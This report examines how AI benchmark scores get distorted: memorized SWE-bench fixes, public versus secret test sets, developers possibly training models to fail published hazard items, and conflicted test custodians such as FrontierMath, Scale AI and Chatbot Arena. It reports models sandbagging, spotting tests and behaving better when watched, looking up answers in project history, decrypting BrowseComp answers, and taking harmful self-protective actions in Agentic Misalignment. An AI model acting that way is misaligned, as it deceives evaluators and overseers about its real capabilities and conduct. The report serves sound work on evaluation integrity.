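OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every task: its own GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 was given the task's identifier, description, tests and original fix. It had 15 turns to draw out what the other model had memorized and could change its instructions, its questions and the opening words of the model's reply. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new information about the task the other model had revealed. A second judge checked that GPT-5 had not supplied the answer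 itself in the strongest cases, and people reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

All three models reproduced details from some tasks, but the published examples differ in how much they prove:

- GPT-5.2 received part of a bug report about missing usernames. It produced the exact condition in the original fix, which also covers missing passwords, something the hint did not mention.
- Gemini 3 Flash received only a task's identifier. It recited details of the description and the fix, including the corrected pattern for checking usernames and the line numbers.
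- Claude Opus 4.5 named the right file and function and quoted a comment and four lines of code word for word. But the fix consisted of deleting those lines. Anyone who takes the test can read them in the project's files, so remembering them is worth little.

OpenAI does not report what share of the tasks the models remembered, or how many points this added to their scores. The 31 nearly impossible tasks make up 6.2% of the test. If GPT-5.2 solved all of them only from memory, memory added 6.2 points to its score, and it may have helped with ordinary tasks too. The models could also have learned the fixes from later versions of the software without seeing SWE-bench. That would still inflate their scores, but keeping the test secret would not have prevented it.

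Contamination also inflates scores most on the faultiest items. If the tests require a name that nobody could guess, a model that has memorized the fix will pass and an equally skilled model that hasn't will fail. Morph, a company that sells access to coding models, lists a developer-reported score of 95% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. If that score covers all 500 tasks, the model failed only 25 and must have passed at least 57 of the 82 faulty ones. Either many of those were more solvable than the engineers thought, or the model had learned what the hidden tests required.

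### Other ways to probe a model's memory

A memory probe needs a baseline, because models can often guess the answer. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a study in which models named the file that needed fixing in up to 76% of SWE-bench tasks and up to 53% of tasks from outside the benchmark. Only the 23-point difference is a sign of exposure. Wohnig and colleagues report that GPT-4 could fill in a hidden answer option for 57% of questions on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test. That figure also means little unless we know how often a model could do this for new questions of the same kind.

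*Cross-Context Verification* proposes giving a model the same problem several times in separate sessions. A model that has memorized the solution should repeat it, while one that works it out should give varying answers. The method needs no access to training data or probabilities. However, it will wrongly flag problems with only one natural answer, and a hazard test has many of these, such as the yeast culture item, where every competent answer is to shake the flask.

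Testers can also compare a model's successful answers with the official ones. *SWE Atlas* (2026) did this for a task in which models write software tests. The tests by Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 shared only about a tenth of their added lines with the reference solution, so the models had not copied it, though a model may still remember the idea of a solution and write it in its own way. According to *SWE Atlas*, Anthropic screened three versions of SWE-bench for signs of memorization before releasing Opus 4.7 and left the suspicious tasks out of its headline scores. This removes the inflation only if the screen catches every memorized task.

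### Disguising familiar items

*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) kept the tasks of SWE-bench Verified but disguised them. It reworded the bug reports, renamed files and functions throughout each project, changed the order of the code and rewrote the parts near the bug. A class called QuerySet might become LedgerSuite. The software still behaved the same way and had the same bug. Any drop in score should come from the loss of familiar cues, provided that the disguise doesn't itself make the tasks harder.

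GPT-5.4-mini fell from 46.8% to 35.6%, GPT-5.1 from 44.6% to 36.2%, and DeepSeek-v4-Flash from 72.8% to 66.8%. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite fell the most, by 14.4 points, but Chen and colleagues tested it only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage. Renaming caused most of the decline. On its own, rewording the bug reports lowered DeepSeek's score by 2 points and did not lower the scores of two other models, so paraphrasing items is a poor way to detect or prevent contamination.

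Unfamiliar and slightly odd names could slow down any programmer. To check this, Chen and colleagues disguised 110 tasks that were newer than GPT-5.4-mini. Because the model solved 17.3% of them both with and without the disguise, they conclude that the disguise does not make tasks harder to solve. But 17.3% is only 19 tasks. GPT-5.4-mini lost about a quarter of its successes when the old tasks were disguised, and luck could hide a proportional loss of four or five tasks here. The disguise also increased the number of steps by 8% on the new tasks and 76% on the old ones, and the larger increase is harder to explain unless the model remembered the old tasks.

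Another part of the study supports their reading. Before the main experiment, Chen and colleagues revealed the bug reports to the models piece by piece, without the code, and had experts judge what the models already knew. Every model could recall details of the fix or its tests for more than 18% of the tasks. By the formula *m*(1 − *a*), memorizing 18% of the answers should add about 12 points to GPT-5.4-mini's disguised score, 11 to GPT-5.1's and 6 to DeepSeek's. The observed losses were 11, 8 and 6 points. The match is rough, and 18% is a minimum, but two quite different methods suggest inflation of about 6 to 11 points on a heavily exposed test.

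### Public and private scores on SWE-bench Pro

Scale AI designed SWE-bench Pro with secrecy in mind. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) divides the benchmark's 1,865 tasks into three sets. The public set has 731 tasks from 11 open-source projects, the held-out set has 858 from 12 other open-source projects, and the commercial set has 276 from the private code of 18 start-ups. The open-source projects all have licenses that require anyone who distributes modified versions to share the code. Deng and colleagues expect these licenses to discourage AI developers from training on the projects.

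GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, solved 41.8% of the public tasks and 15.7% of the commercial ones. Publication may not account for this whole gap, because the test conditions may have differed. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* page notes that some models had a limit of 50 turns and a capped budget, while others had 250 turns and no cap. In an earlier comparison on the same page, GPT-5 scored 23.1% on the public set and 14.9% on the commercial one, a gap of 8 points. Its public score later rose by almost 19 points under different settings, more than twice that gap. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 22.7% on the public set and 17.8% on the commercial one, a difference that chance could explain.

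Newer scores allow a fairer comparison because the four models below all ran with mini-swe-agent, a simple program that lets a model work on a computer. The scores come from Morph's copies of both of Scale's rankings, and the intervals for the gaps follow from the margins of error that Scale reports.

| Model | Public set | Commercial set | Gap in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 61.5% | 51.5% | 10 (4 to 16) |
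| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 43.4% | 16 (9 to 23) |
| Muse Spark | 55.0% | 44.7% | 10 (3 to 17) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.9% | 47.1% | 5 (−2 to 12) |

The commercial set may simply be harder, and Deng and colleagues attribute its lower scores to the difficulty of company code. The intervals are also too narrow, because they treat the tasks as independent when they come from a few projects. Scale Labs found that models solved fewer than 10% of the tasks in some projects, while certain models solved more than half in others. If projects typically differ from the average by 12 points, choosing 11 projects for one set and 18 for the other could produce a gap of 9 points by chance.

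Comparing the models with each other removes some of this problem. If the commercial set were equally harder for every model, all four would lose about the same number of points. GPT-5.4 lost 11 points more than Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.4 may have had greater exposure to the public projects, or it could be worse at the kind of software that start-ups write. This gap is also the largest of the six pairwise differences, and the margin of error is about 10 points, so it is weak evidence.

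The held-out set would give a better answer, since Deng and colleagues built it to mirror the public set and detect overfitting, but Scale Labs does not publish results for it. OpenAI ran its memory probes on SWE-bench Pro and found fewer and milder signs of contamination than in SWE-bench Verified, and no model recited a complete fix. OpenAI therefore recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after an audit found that about 30% of the public tasks were broken.

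The gap between scores on the two sets also doesn't reveal cheating that works equally well on both. Morph describes a March 2026 report that the test environments contained each project's full history, including the fix, and that Claude Opus 4.6 had looked up the answer there in 21 of 100 tasks. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings after finding that some models did this. If the secret tasks also come with each project's full history, both scores rise and the gap stays the same.

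### Applying the methods to hazard tests

Software projects get far more exposure than most hazard tests. Their fixes were public before anyone built a benchmark from them, and many websites copy and discuss the code. A biology item that an expert writes from an unpublished procedure starts with no exposure. An estimate of 6 to 11 points is therefore probably too high for accidental inflation on a newly published biology test, although a developer that deliberately trains on the published items could inflate its score by more than that.

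Public hacking challenges are more like SWE-bench, because people post solutions online. A tester can disguise them in much the same way, by renaming files and accounts, moving the flaw to another part of the program and planting a new flag. The tester should also disguise some challenges that are newer than the model. If disguising lowers the success rate only on the old ones, the model had probably memorized their solutions. Laboratory items are harder to disguise. Replacing yeast with another organism may change the correct answer, so an expert has to check every variant.

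Comparing Meta's public and private biology tests would not settle the matter either, because the tests differ in how dangerous their content is as well as in exposure. The random split avoids this problem for the model that scored 64% on the published items and 56% on the secret ones, and the regulator should base its decision on the 56%. If the secret score had been higher by more than chance could explain, exposure could not account for the difference, and the regulator would have to ask whether the developer had trained the model to fail the published items.

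## Tests on which the developer wants a low score

A high score on a hazard test can delay a release or require expensive safeguards, so a developer may prefer its model to score low. Training the model to do badly on the published items can then hide a danger. A danger can also stay hidden if the model recognizes the test and responds differently than it otherwise would.

Suppose a model correctly answers 225 of the 500 published troubleshooting items (45%) and 320 of the 500 secret ones (64%). A regulator who saw only the published score would place the model well below the 60% threshold and allow the release. The 95% interval for the 19-point gap runs from 13 to 25 points, so luck is not a plausible explanation. The interval for the secret score runs from just under 60% to 68%, so the model is probably, but not certainly, over the threshold.

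If a model can answer a share *a* of unfamiliar items, and something makes it fail a share *s* of the published ones, its score on the published items is (1 − *s*)*a* and the shortfall is *sa*. In the example, *s* is 30%, or about 148 items. This shortfall grows as models improve, while the inflation from memorized answers, *m*(1 − *a*), shrinks. A model that could answer 90% of unfamiliar items and failed the same 148 would lose 27 percentage points. Suppression is therefore easiest to detect in the most capable models.

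But equal scores on the two sets do not rule it out. If the model in the example had also memorized 100 published answers, it would gain 36 correct answers. Training it to fail 56 other published items would cancel that gain.

### Leaks, refusals and removed knowledge

Accidental contamination usually raises a dangerous-capability score. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, published in April 2026, includes results on MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions that Meta uses to judge whether a model could speed up AI development. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 52.0 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 40.7, compared with 15.8 for Muse Spark, but Meta noticed that the two higher-scoring models seemed to recall winning solutions in some competitions. A developer whose model has an inflated score has a strong incentive to disclose the leak, because doing so makes the model look less dangerous.

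Training models to refuse dangerous requests has the opposite effect. It is a real safeguard when it covers a whole subject, but if it covers only the published prompts, it lowers the violation rate only on those prompts. On a capability test, a refusal normally counts as a wrong answer. Testers can leave refusals out of the calculation, as Meta did in its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026). If the model in the example openly refused 148 published items and got 225 of the other 352 right, dropping the refusals would restore its score to 64%. This correction fails if the model refuses mainly the hard items, or if it gives wrong answers instead of refusing. Frequent refusals also leave too few answers to score, which is why Meta reports no chemical or biological capability results for the Claude models it used for comparison.

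A developer can also train a model to lose particular knowledge. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy was released in 2024 partly to measure such methods. If the training removes a whole subject, the lower score is accurate. But a developer could remove only the knowledge that the published items test. The model might then no longer know that a yeast flask needs shaking but still be able to diagnose a lack of air in a bacterial culture. Counting refusals would not reveal this, because the model would not refuse. Testers should plan for such narrow removal, although it is not a documented practice.

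A model might also answer wrongly on purpose because it expects a high score to have consequences for it. Meta did not find sufficient evidence that Muse Spark did this spontaneously on its dangerous-capability tests.

### Published prompts and their rewordings

In *Why Safety Prompts Should Stay Out of Public View*, Libert and Henselmans (2026) of the Aithos Foundation found that models behaved worse on a published prompt than on new versions of it. The opposite would be expected if developers had trained the models to refuse the published prompt. The prompt dates from November 2023 and tests whether a model will take part in illegal insider trading. Libert and Henselmans wrote 200 versions with the same meaning: 50 much shorter than the original, 50 slightly shorter, 50 slightly longer and 50 much longer. They gave every version to each of eight models 100 times.

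Aithos Foundation's *Why Safety Prompts Should Stay Out of Training Data* gives the full results. Claude Sonnet 4 refused every time. Qwen 3 broke the law in about 31% of runs with the published prompt, but almost never with the much shorter versions and rarely with the much longer ones. Llama 3.3 broke it in more than 85% of runs with the published prompt and in close to zero with the much shorter versions. A regulator using only the published prompt would have overestimated how often the latter two models break the law.

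The foundation suspects that exposure to the prompt during training created these blind spots, but its own results give reasons for doubt. Claude Haiku 3, whose training data predate the prompt, also did worst on the published version and others of similar length. Qwen 3 failed about as often on rewordings of similar length as on the original, so remembering the exact words cannot be the whole cause. Researchers also tend to publish prompts that succeed in provoking bad behavior, and most changes to such a prompt will make it less provocative. Finally, all the versions in the experiment are of a single scenario.

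Wording can greatly affect a model's behavior even if the model has had no exposure to the test. In an earlier study of insider trading, *Minor Wording Changes, Major Shifts in AI Behavior*, Henselmans and Prinzhorn (2025) found that superficial changes, such as paraphrased sentences or different formatting, raised three models' violation rates from zero to between 70% and 88%. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) describes a similar instability in answers to questions. Models sometimes got the original right and a paraphrase wrong, as contamination would predict, but in many other cases the reverse was true.

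Other comparisons do point to false reassurance. *Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) found that ten models refused nearly all the harmful requests in a well-known public set, but complied with most of them when they were reworded. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) examined ten filters that developers place around a model to catch harmful requests. It reports a 57.2% drop in performance on new prompts that did not come from public benchmarks, and suggests contamination as a possible cause. New prompts can also be harder to recognize as harmful. These studies show that a good result on public prompts may not carry over to others, but not how much of the difference comes from training on the public prompts.

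### Models that recognize a test

A model may behave differently because it has noticed that it is being tested. To find out how often Muse Spark noticed, Meta used another model to search its written reasoning for signs of suspicion. Muse Spark suspected a test in an average of 17.6% of samples from public sets and 1.0% of samples from internal ones that Meta had not publicly discussed. (The report's summary gives 19.8% and 2.0%, but the detailed results average to roughly the lower pair.)

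These averages weight every set equally. Pooling all the samples gives rates of about 10% for the public sets and 1% for the internal ones. Two versions of DeceptionBench, a public test of whether models will deceive, produced rates of about 36%, while the other four public sets ranged from 7% to 12%. A prompt that tells a model to lie looks like a test even to a model that has never seen it. Meta says the difference between public and internal sets may arise because Muse Spark read about the public tests during training or because the internal scenarios were more realistic. Randomly splitting one pool of scenarios into public and secret sets would separate these explanations, but Meta compared different tests.

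Meta then compared the samples in which Muse Spark's output expressed suspicion with the rest. The difference was statistically significant in three of the tests, and in all three the model's behavior looked better in the samples with suspicion. AbstentionBench tests whether a model declines to answer when it lacks the information to do so. Muse Spark correctly declined in 82% of the samples with suspicion and 57% of the others. But only 8.5% of samples contained suspicion, so even if it caused the entire difference, it raised the overall score by only about two points. The effect may be smaller, since an obvious trap is both easier to recognize as a test and easier to avoid.

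Muse Spark 1.1, released in July 2026, voiced suspicion of being tested more often. It did so in 75% of samples from Agentic Misalignment, a published test in which an AI agent in a fictional company can protect itself or its goals only by doing harm, but in only 0.8% of samples from Meta's internal test of flattery. In Agentic Misalignment, Meta found harmful actions in 0.3% of the samples with voiced suspicion and 4.1% of the others. The overall rate of 1.1% may therefore understate how often the model would act harmfully if it took the situation to be real. However, the previous version acted harmfully in 47.7% of samples, so voiced suspicion accounts for little of the improvement. A secret set of matching scenarios would show whether the rest of the improvement extends beyond the published ones. Three other tests showed no significant effect of suspicion.

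Suspicion was much rarer on tests of dangerous capability. On the chemical and biological sets, the rate never exceeded 2.1% for the first Muse Spark, and the two highest rates were on published questions from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. A multiple-choice chemistry question looks like an ordinary exam question, so it gives a model little reason to think about safety testing. All these figures are minimums, because a model can recognize a test without writing that down.

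Keeping the items secret prevents a model from memorizing them but not from detecting that a scenario is artificial. When Meta asked the models directly whether each task came from a safety test, Muse Spark correctly identified 43% of the test tasks and Gemini 3.1 Pro identified 90%. A model that labeled every task a test would have scored 100%, so these figures do not prove that either model can distinguish tests from real use.

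More models appear to recognize when they are being tested. In *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, Chow (2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of testing to nearly the level of US models within a few months. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5.2 a high score for awareness in 43% of its audit transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic's scale is meant to capture awareness that influences a model's choices, but cheema objects that the company says little about how the behavior changes or in which direction.

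Recognizing a test can raise or lower a model's score. It raises the score in cases like those in Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026), where the model recognized a published test of web research and decrypted its answers.

### The Volkswagen precedent

Car makers also want low results on emissions tests, and Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected when they were being tested. US regulators certified cars in a laboratory, where each car ran on rollers through a published sequence of speeds. According to the notice of violation that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued in September 2015, the software in nearly half a million cars tracked steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure. When these matched the test, the software ran the emission controls fully. On the road it reduced them, and the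 cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

Engineers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy when they measured emissions from cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled the cars for a software update. California's air regulator then tested an updated car on its own sequence, in effect rewording a published item by repeating one section of the official test again and again. Emissions kept rising as the sequence went on.

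After the scandal, the emission limits stayed public and the test conditions became less predictable. The EPA told manufacturers that it might test cars under any conditions the cars could reasonably meet in normal use, and officials declined to say which. From 2017 the European Union required a road test for new models, with routes, traffic and weather that vary within published ranges. Road tests were less precise, and the EU at first let cars emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road, partly to allow for errors in portable instruments and partly to give manufacturers time to adapt. Anti-doping authorities likewise publish the list of banned substances but not when they will test.

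The comparison with AI is imperfect because a language model can learn to recognize tests without anyone intending it, and no particular line of code is responsible. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the switch deliberately, and an investigator could find it in the software.

The closest equivalent of a road test for AI is to compare a model's behavior in tests with its behavior in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, did this at OpenAI for agents that encounter a warning, restriction or obstacle during a long task. All six models handled these situations worse in tests than in comparable real use, the opposite of what Volkswagen's cars did. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. A correct description of what the evaluation measured substantially raised its success rate, and a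 false description substantially lowered it. The gap between tests and real use was largest in the models that most often guessed the evaluation's purpose wrongly.

A small experiment, also posted on LessWrong, seems to contradict this. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempts models to cheat. Adding one line that called the task part of a benchmark of agent behavior cut the rate of cheating from 34% to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The line also hints at what the benchmark measures, so it may have worked in the way that Hsu and Arnesen describe. The result comes from a couple of days' work on one task, and peralice calls it tentative.

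Comparing test results with real use is useful for tests of behavior, but it helps little with tests of dangerous capabilities, because few users ask a model to do the most dangerous things it can do.

### Finding the cause of a low score

A tester can tell these distortions apart with three main tools: a secret twin set, families of reworded items, and a version of the model without refusal training. The table shows the results that the first and third tools would give for a model that could answer 64% of unfamiliar items if nothing lowered its score. The figures are invented. The last column gives the score on the published set, then the score on the secret set.

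| What happened | Published set | Secret set | Without refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 published answers leaked into the training data | 71% | 64% | 71%, 64% |
| The developer trained refusals on published items only | 45% | 64% | 64%, 64% |
| The developer trained refusals on the whole subject | 45% | 45% | 64%, 64% |
| The developer removed only the tested knowledge | 45% | 64% | 45%, 64% |
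| The model holds back whenever a question looks like a test | 45% | 45% | 45% to 64% on both |

The twin set detects narrow refusal training and narrow removal of knowledge but cannot distinguish them. It also misses anything that lowers both scores equally, such as refusal training on the whole subject. That training may be a good safeguard, but the capability remains for anyone who gets around the refusals. If a model performs below its ability on everything that looks like a test, the tester needs items that resemble ordinary work.

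Rewordings help when the custodian has no twin set, or wants to know whether an item's exact wording matters. Because wording alone can change a model's behavior, the tester should also reword some secret items as a control. Suppose the model scores 45% on the published originals and 62% on their rewordings, but 64% on the secret originals and 63% on their rewordings. Rewording the secret items made almost no difference, so the 17-point rise on the published items suggests that the model was trained on their original wording. Adding scenarios is more useful than adding versions of each one, since 200 versions of one insider-trading prompt still test only one situation.

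Testing the version without refusal training shows what the model could do if its safeguards failed. Meta prepared such a version of each Muse Spark model to estimate an upper bound on capability. In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should report results from both before and after adding safeguards. They had no access to unprotected models, so they measured knowledge with chemistry questions mild enough to pass the safety filters, then rewrote the questions as realistic dangerous requests to test refusals. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both answered 70–75% of the questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%. Both tests were needed to show that the models had similar knowledge but refused at different rates.

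The tester usually has to rely on the developer to supply the right version without refusal training. One check is to give both versions some harmless questions, on which they should score about the same. The regulator can act on the model that scored 45% on the published set and 64% on the secret set before learning the cause of the gap, because the secret score is already above the threshold. If the version without refusal training scores 64% on both sets, the developer has to explain why the model's refusals cover mainly the published items. If that version still scores 45% on the published set, the regulator should ask what the developer removed from the model.

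## Choosing who keeps the secret questions

A secret set can expose a model that was trained to fail the published items, but only if the developer has never seen the secret ones. If the custodian had shown the developer both halves of the troubleshooting test, the developer could have trained the model to score 45% on each, and comparing the scores would not have exposed the training. The custodian may also choose the items, mark the answers and decide how many times a developer can submit a model. Outsiders cannot check most of this work when the items are secret, so the custodian's income and loyalties matter more than they would for a public test.

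### Five kinds of custodian

The table gives typical strengths and weaknesses. Individual organizations differ, especially in security.

| Custodian | Income | Need for developers' goodwill | Expertise | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government institute, such as NIST | Taxes | Low if the law requires testing, otherwise considerable | Strong in measurement, with access to weapons specialists elsewhere in government | Can hold classified material |
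| Nonprofit evaluator, such as Epoch AI | Grants, and paid work for developers | High for unreleased models | Deep in a few subjects | Small staff and budget |
| Industry consortium, such as MLCommons | Members and sponsors, including developers | High, since developers supply money and staff | Broad, including people who build the models | Must keep items from its own members |
| University group, such as the one behind HELM | Research grants | Low for released models, high for others | Strong, but students and researchers move on | Open networks and a habit of publishing |
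| Commercial data company, such as Scale AI | Sales to developers | High, since developers are its customers | Large pools of paid experts | Professional, but many contractors may see items |

Truong and colleagues rate trust in NIST and HELM as high and trust in Scale AI's rankings as moderate. They value NIST's lack of a commercial stake in the results. Six of the seven researchers work at Stanford, which runs HELM, so their rating of HELM is not entirely disinterested.

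Most custodians need developers' permission to test a model before its release, so "you have to stay on their good side," as Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the evaluation organization METR, says in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). Some testers told Axios that they now get days with a new model instead of weeks, and testers often share a single connection that limits how many questions they can send. Chan attributes these problems to access being voluntary. A custodian that fears losing access can please a developer without falsifying a score, by postponing a harsh report or dropping a group of items after the developer complains about them.

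Good test questions are also expensive. The head of the evaluation company EquiStamp told Axios that a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test would require unpublished software flaws, which cost $50,000 to $100,000 each. Twenty such flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million. AI developers can easily afford that, which makes them tempting sponsors.

### FrontierMath: a developer pays for the questions

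Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, in November 2024. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, more than 60 mathematicians created the problems, and OpenAI's funding became public only when the company announced a record score for its model o3.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* sets out the terms of its contract with OpenAI. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. It has the statements and solutions for 250 and was to receive only the statements for the other 50. Epoch AI can test any company's models and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. It also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement, which it requested before the November announcement but received only shortly before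 OpenAI announced o3. The contract allowed Epoch AI to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, but many of them did not know.

*A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, by the economist Paul Romer, quotes Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, confirming that OpenAI had used its copy of the FrontierMath dataset to test o3 in-house. Epoch AI had not yet verified the resulting 25% score. In the LessWrong discussion *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch AI's reply mentions a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the problems. There is no public evidence that OpenAI broke this agreement. But a developer can benefit from having the problems without training on them, for example by testing several versions of a model and releasing the one that scores best.

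The 50 withheld solutions give limited protection. If a model scores about 25% overall, its scores on the 50 problems with withheld solutions and on the other 250 would have to differ by more than 13 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation. OpenAI could also pay mathematicians to solve the 50 problems from their statements. This would be a modest expense for a large company, since a typical problem takes a specialist several hours and the hardest take days.

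Epoch AI acknowledged that it should have been more open, and promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part. Epoch AI's *Funders* now lists paid work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, but not the amounts. Donors provide most of Epoch AI's money. The largest donor is the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, which has given about $48 million since 2022, including nearly $23 million in October 2026. Donations can also create bias, since a donor worried about dangerous AI may be more willing to fund an evaluator that finds danger. Epoch AI also invests some of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks.

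Ownership of the original problems has not changed. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* discloses that OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of the test. It also reports that Epoch AI revised the test in June 2026 to address errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. Only 12 of the remaining 338 problems are public, so outsiders had little chance of finding the mistakes. OpenAI paid for an audit of the FrontierMath data that same year.

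Epoch AI chose different terms for a later collection of unsolved problems. A grant from Schmidt Sciences supported the work, and the problems are public because nobody knows the answers. According to its *FrontierMath* announcement, Epoch AI sells access to the programs that check solutions, with uniform terms for all buyers and no exclusive deals. OpenAI is again a client, but its competitors can now buy the same access.

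The original contract would cause more harm if it covered a hazard test. A developer that owned 250 of the secret troubleshooting items could see which ones its model answered correctly and train the model to fail them. The developer could also refuse to let a regulator read the items.

### SEAL: a custodian that sells training data

Scale AI ranks models on unpublished questions in its SEAL leaderboards. According to Truong and colleagues, it excludes models that may have been exposed to the questions through a developer's servers. The company also sells developers human-written examples and ratings for training. Sacra's *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs* puts its annualized revenue at $1.5 billion and its valuation at $29 billion when Meta invested in June 2025. Meta took 49% of the company and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, who now leads Meta's AI work.

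Scale AI therefore tests the models of its customers and of its largest investor, Meta. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 led on both the public and the private set in the SWE-bench Pro comparison above. There is no evidence that Meta had an advantage, but outsiders cannot rule one out without seeing the private tasks.

*Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (Bansal and Maini, 2024) argues that when a company sells both training data and evaluations, its private rankings are unreliable even if it is honest. The company has a financial reason to choose questions that suit its clients, and its training data may contain questions similar to those in the test. If the same experts write training examples and grade the test, a model trained on their examples will tend to give the kind of answer they like.

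Bansal and Maini simulated the last problem with language models in place of experts. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each answered 10,000 instructions, and one copy of a Mistral model was trained on each set of answers. The two copies then answered 805 new questions, and GPT-4o and Claude each judged which copy had done better. GPT-4o chose the copy trained on GPT-4o's answers in 50.7% of cases, while Claude did so in only 39.1%. Changing the judge shifted that copy's rating by 44 points on the scale used for chatbot rankings.

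This difference is too large to be luck, but it may not be favoritism. The numbers could look the same if the copy trained on Claude's answers was better and GPT-4o was the less discerning judge. Bansal and Maini report a self-bias of 12.9% for GPT-4o and 10.5% for Claude, but these are a single finding, because both figures come from dividing the same difference of 93 verdicts by different totals. Human experts' answers also vary more than repeated answers from one language model, so the effect in a real company could be smaller.

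The 805 questions were public, so secrecy played no part in the simulated bias. To separate the effects of secrecy from those of the business, suppose Scale AI published its questions and kept selling data. Its graders would still favor answers in the style they had taught, and the company would still want to please clients, although outsiders could more easily catch it favoring them. Now suppose a custodian with no data business kept the same questions secret. Its graders would not have helped train the models, but faulty questions could stay uncorrected for a long time. Epoch AI made its major correction to FrontierMath about 19 months after introducing the test.

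The company's data business creates overlap between training data and test questions. Because the questions are secret, this overlap gives the company's clients an advantage, since only they have practiced on similar material. If the test were public, every developer could do so.

Bansal and Maini's evidence supports their recommendation to separate evaluation from the sale of training data, but it isn't an argument against secret questions. The grading problem is also smaller in a test with a fixed answer key, because a scientist marking the yeast item has little discretion, much less than someone judging whether a reply is harmful.

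### Chatbot Arena: extra attempts for some developers

Chatbot Arena shows visitors two anonymous answers to their question and ranks models by the visitors' votes. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined 2 million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers. They found that some developers tested many unreleased versions under false names and published only the score of the version they released. Between January and March 2025, the researchers counted 27 such versions from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 from Google, but saw none from academic laboratories. Several of the researchers disclose that they work at Cohere, a developer that competes on the same leaderboard.

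To show the effect, they submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, and four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models ranked between them.

Arena, as the organization is now called, replied that the margins of error for the identical copies overlap, so the difference was ordinary noise. This is true, but a developer that can discard the lower score benefits from the noise. The programmer Simon Willison complained that Arena's first response did not address this kind of cherry-picking.

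The two sides also disagree about the size of the benefit. Arena objected that the original simulation drew scores from a bell curve whose width the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note on the dispute, makes the same point and puts the effect at a tenth of the claimed size or less. Singh and colleagues' revised simulation, which models individual votes, gives a gain of about 50 points from testing 20 versions, though their summary still gives 100 points from ten versions. Arena estimates a gain of 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes.

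Much of this disagreement comes from different assumptions about the models being compared. Arena's estimate assumes that they are identical, so it measures only luck. Singh and colleagues assume that the versions differ in quality, so choosing the best one brings a real gain in votes. Arena regards that as a benefit because it helps developers find their best model. Singh and colleagues worry that the chosen version may suit Arena's voters without being better at anything else.

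Luck affects Arena scores less over time because new votes keep arriving after a model's release. A hazard test with a single official result has no such correction. Suppose a model can answer 62% of all possible troubleshooting items, just above the 60% threshold. On 500 randomly drawn items, it has a 17% chance of scoring below 60%. If the developer can take the test ten times with fresh items and report only the lowest score, that chance rises to 84%.

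Each attempt can also reveal questions. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 open-weight models together received 30%. When they increased the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena points out that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses an AI judge, so the gain on Arena itself may differ. The experiment still shows that training on a custodian's questions can raise a model's score on similar ones.

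Arena denies giving large companies special treatment. It says that any developer may submit as many versions as the site can handle, and that it helped Cohere test nine. LMSYS (2024), the group then running the site, published rules in March 2024 that already allowed private testing and gave developers samples of up to 20% of the votes. But Arena didn't promise to state explicitly that everyone could test several versions until after it was criticized, so some developers may not have known they could.

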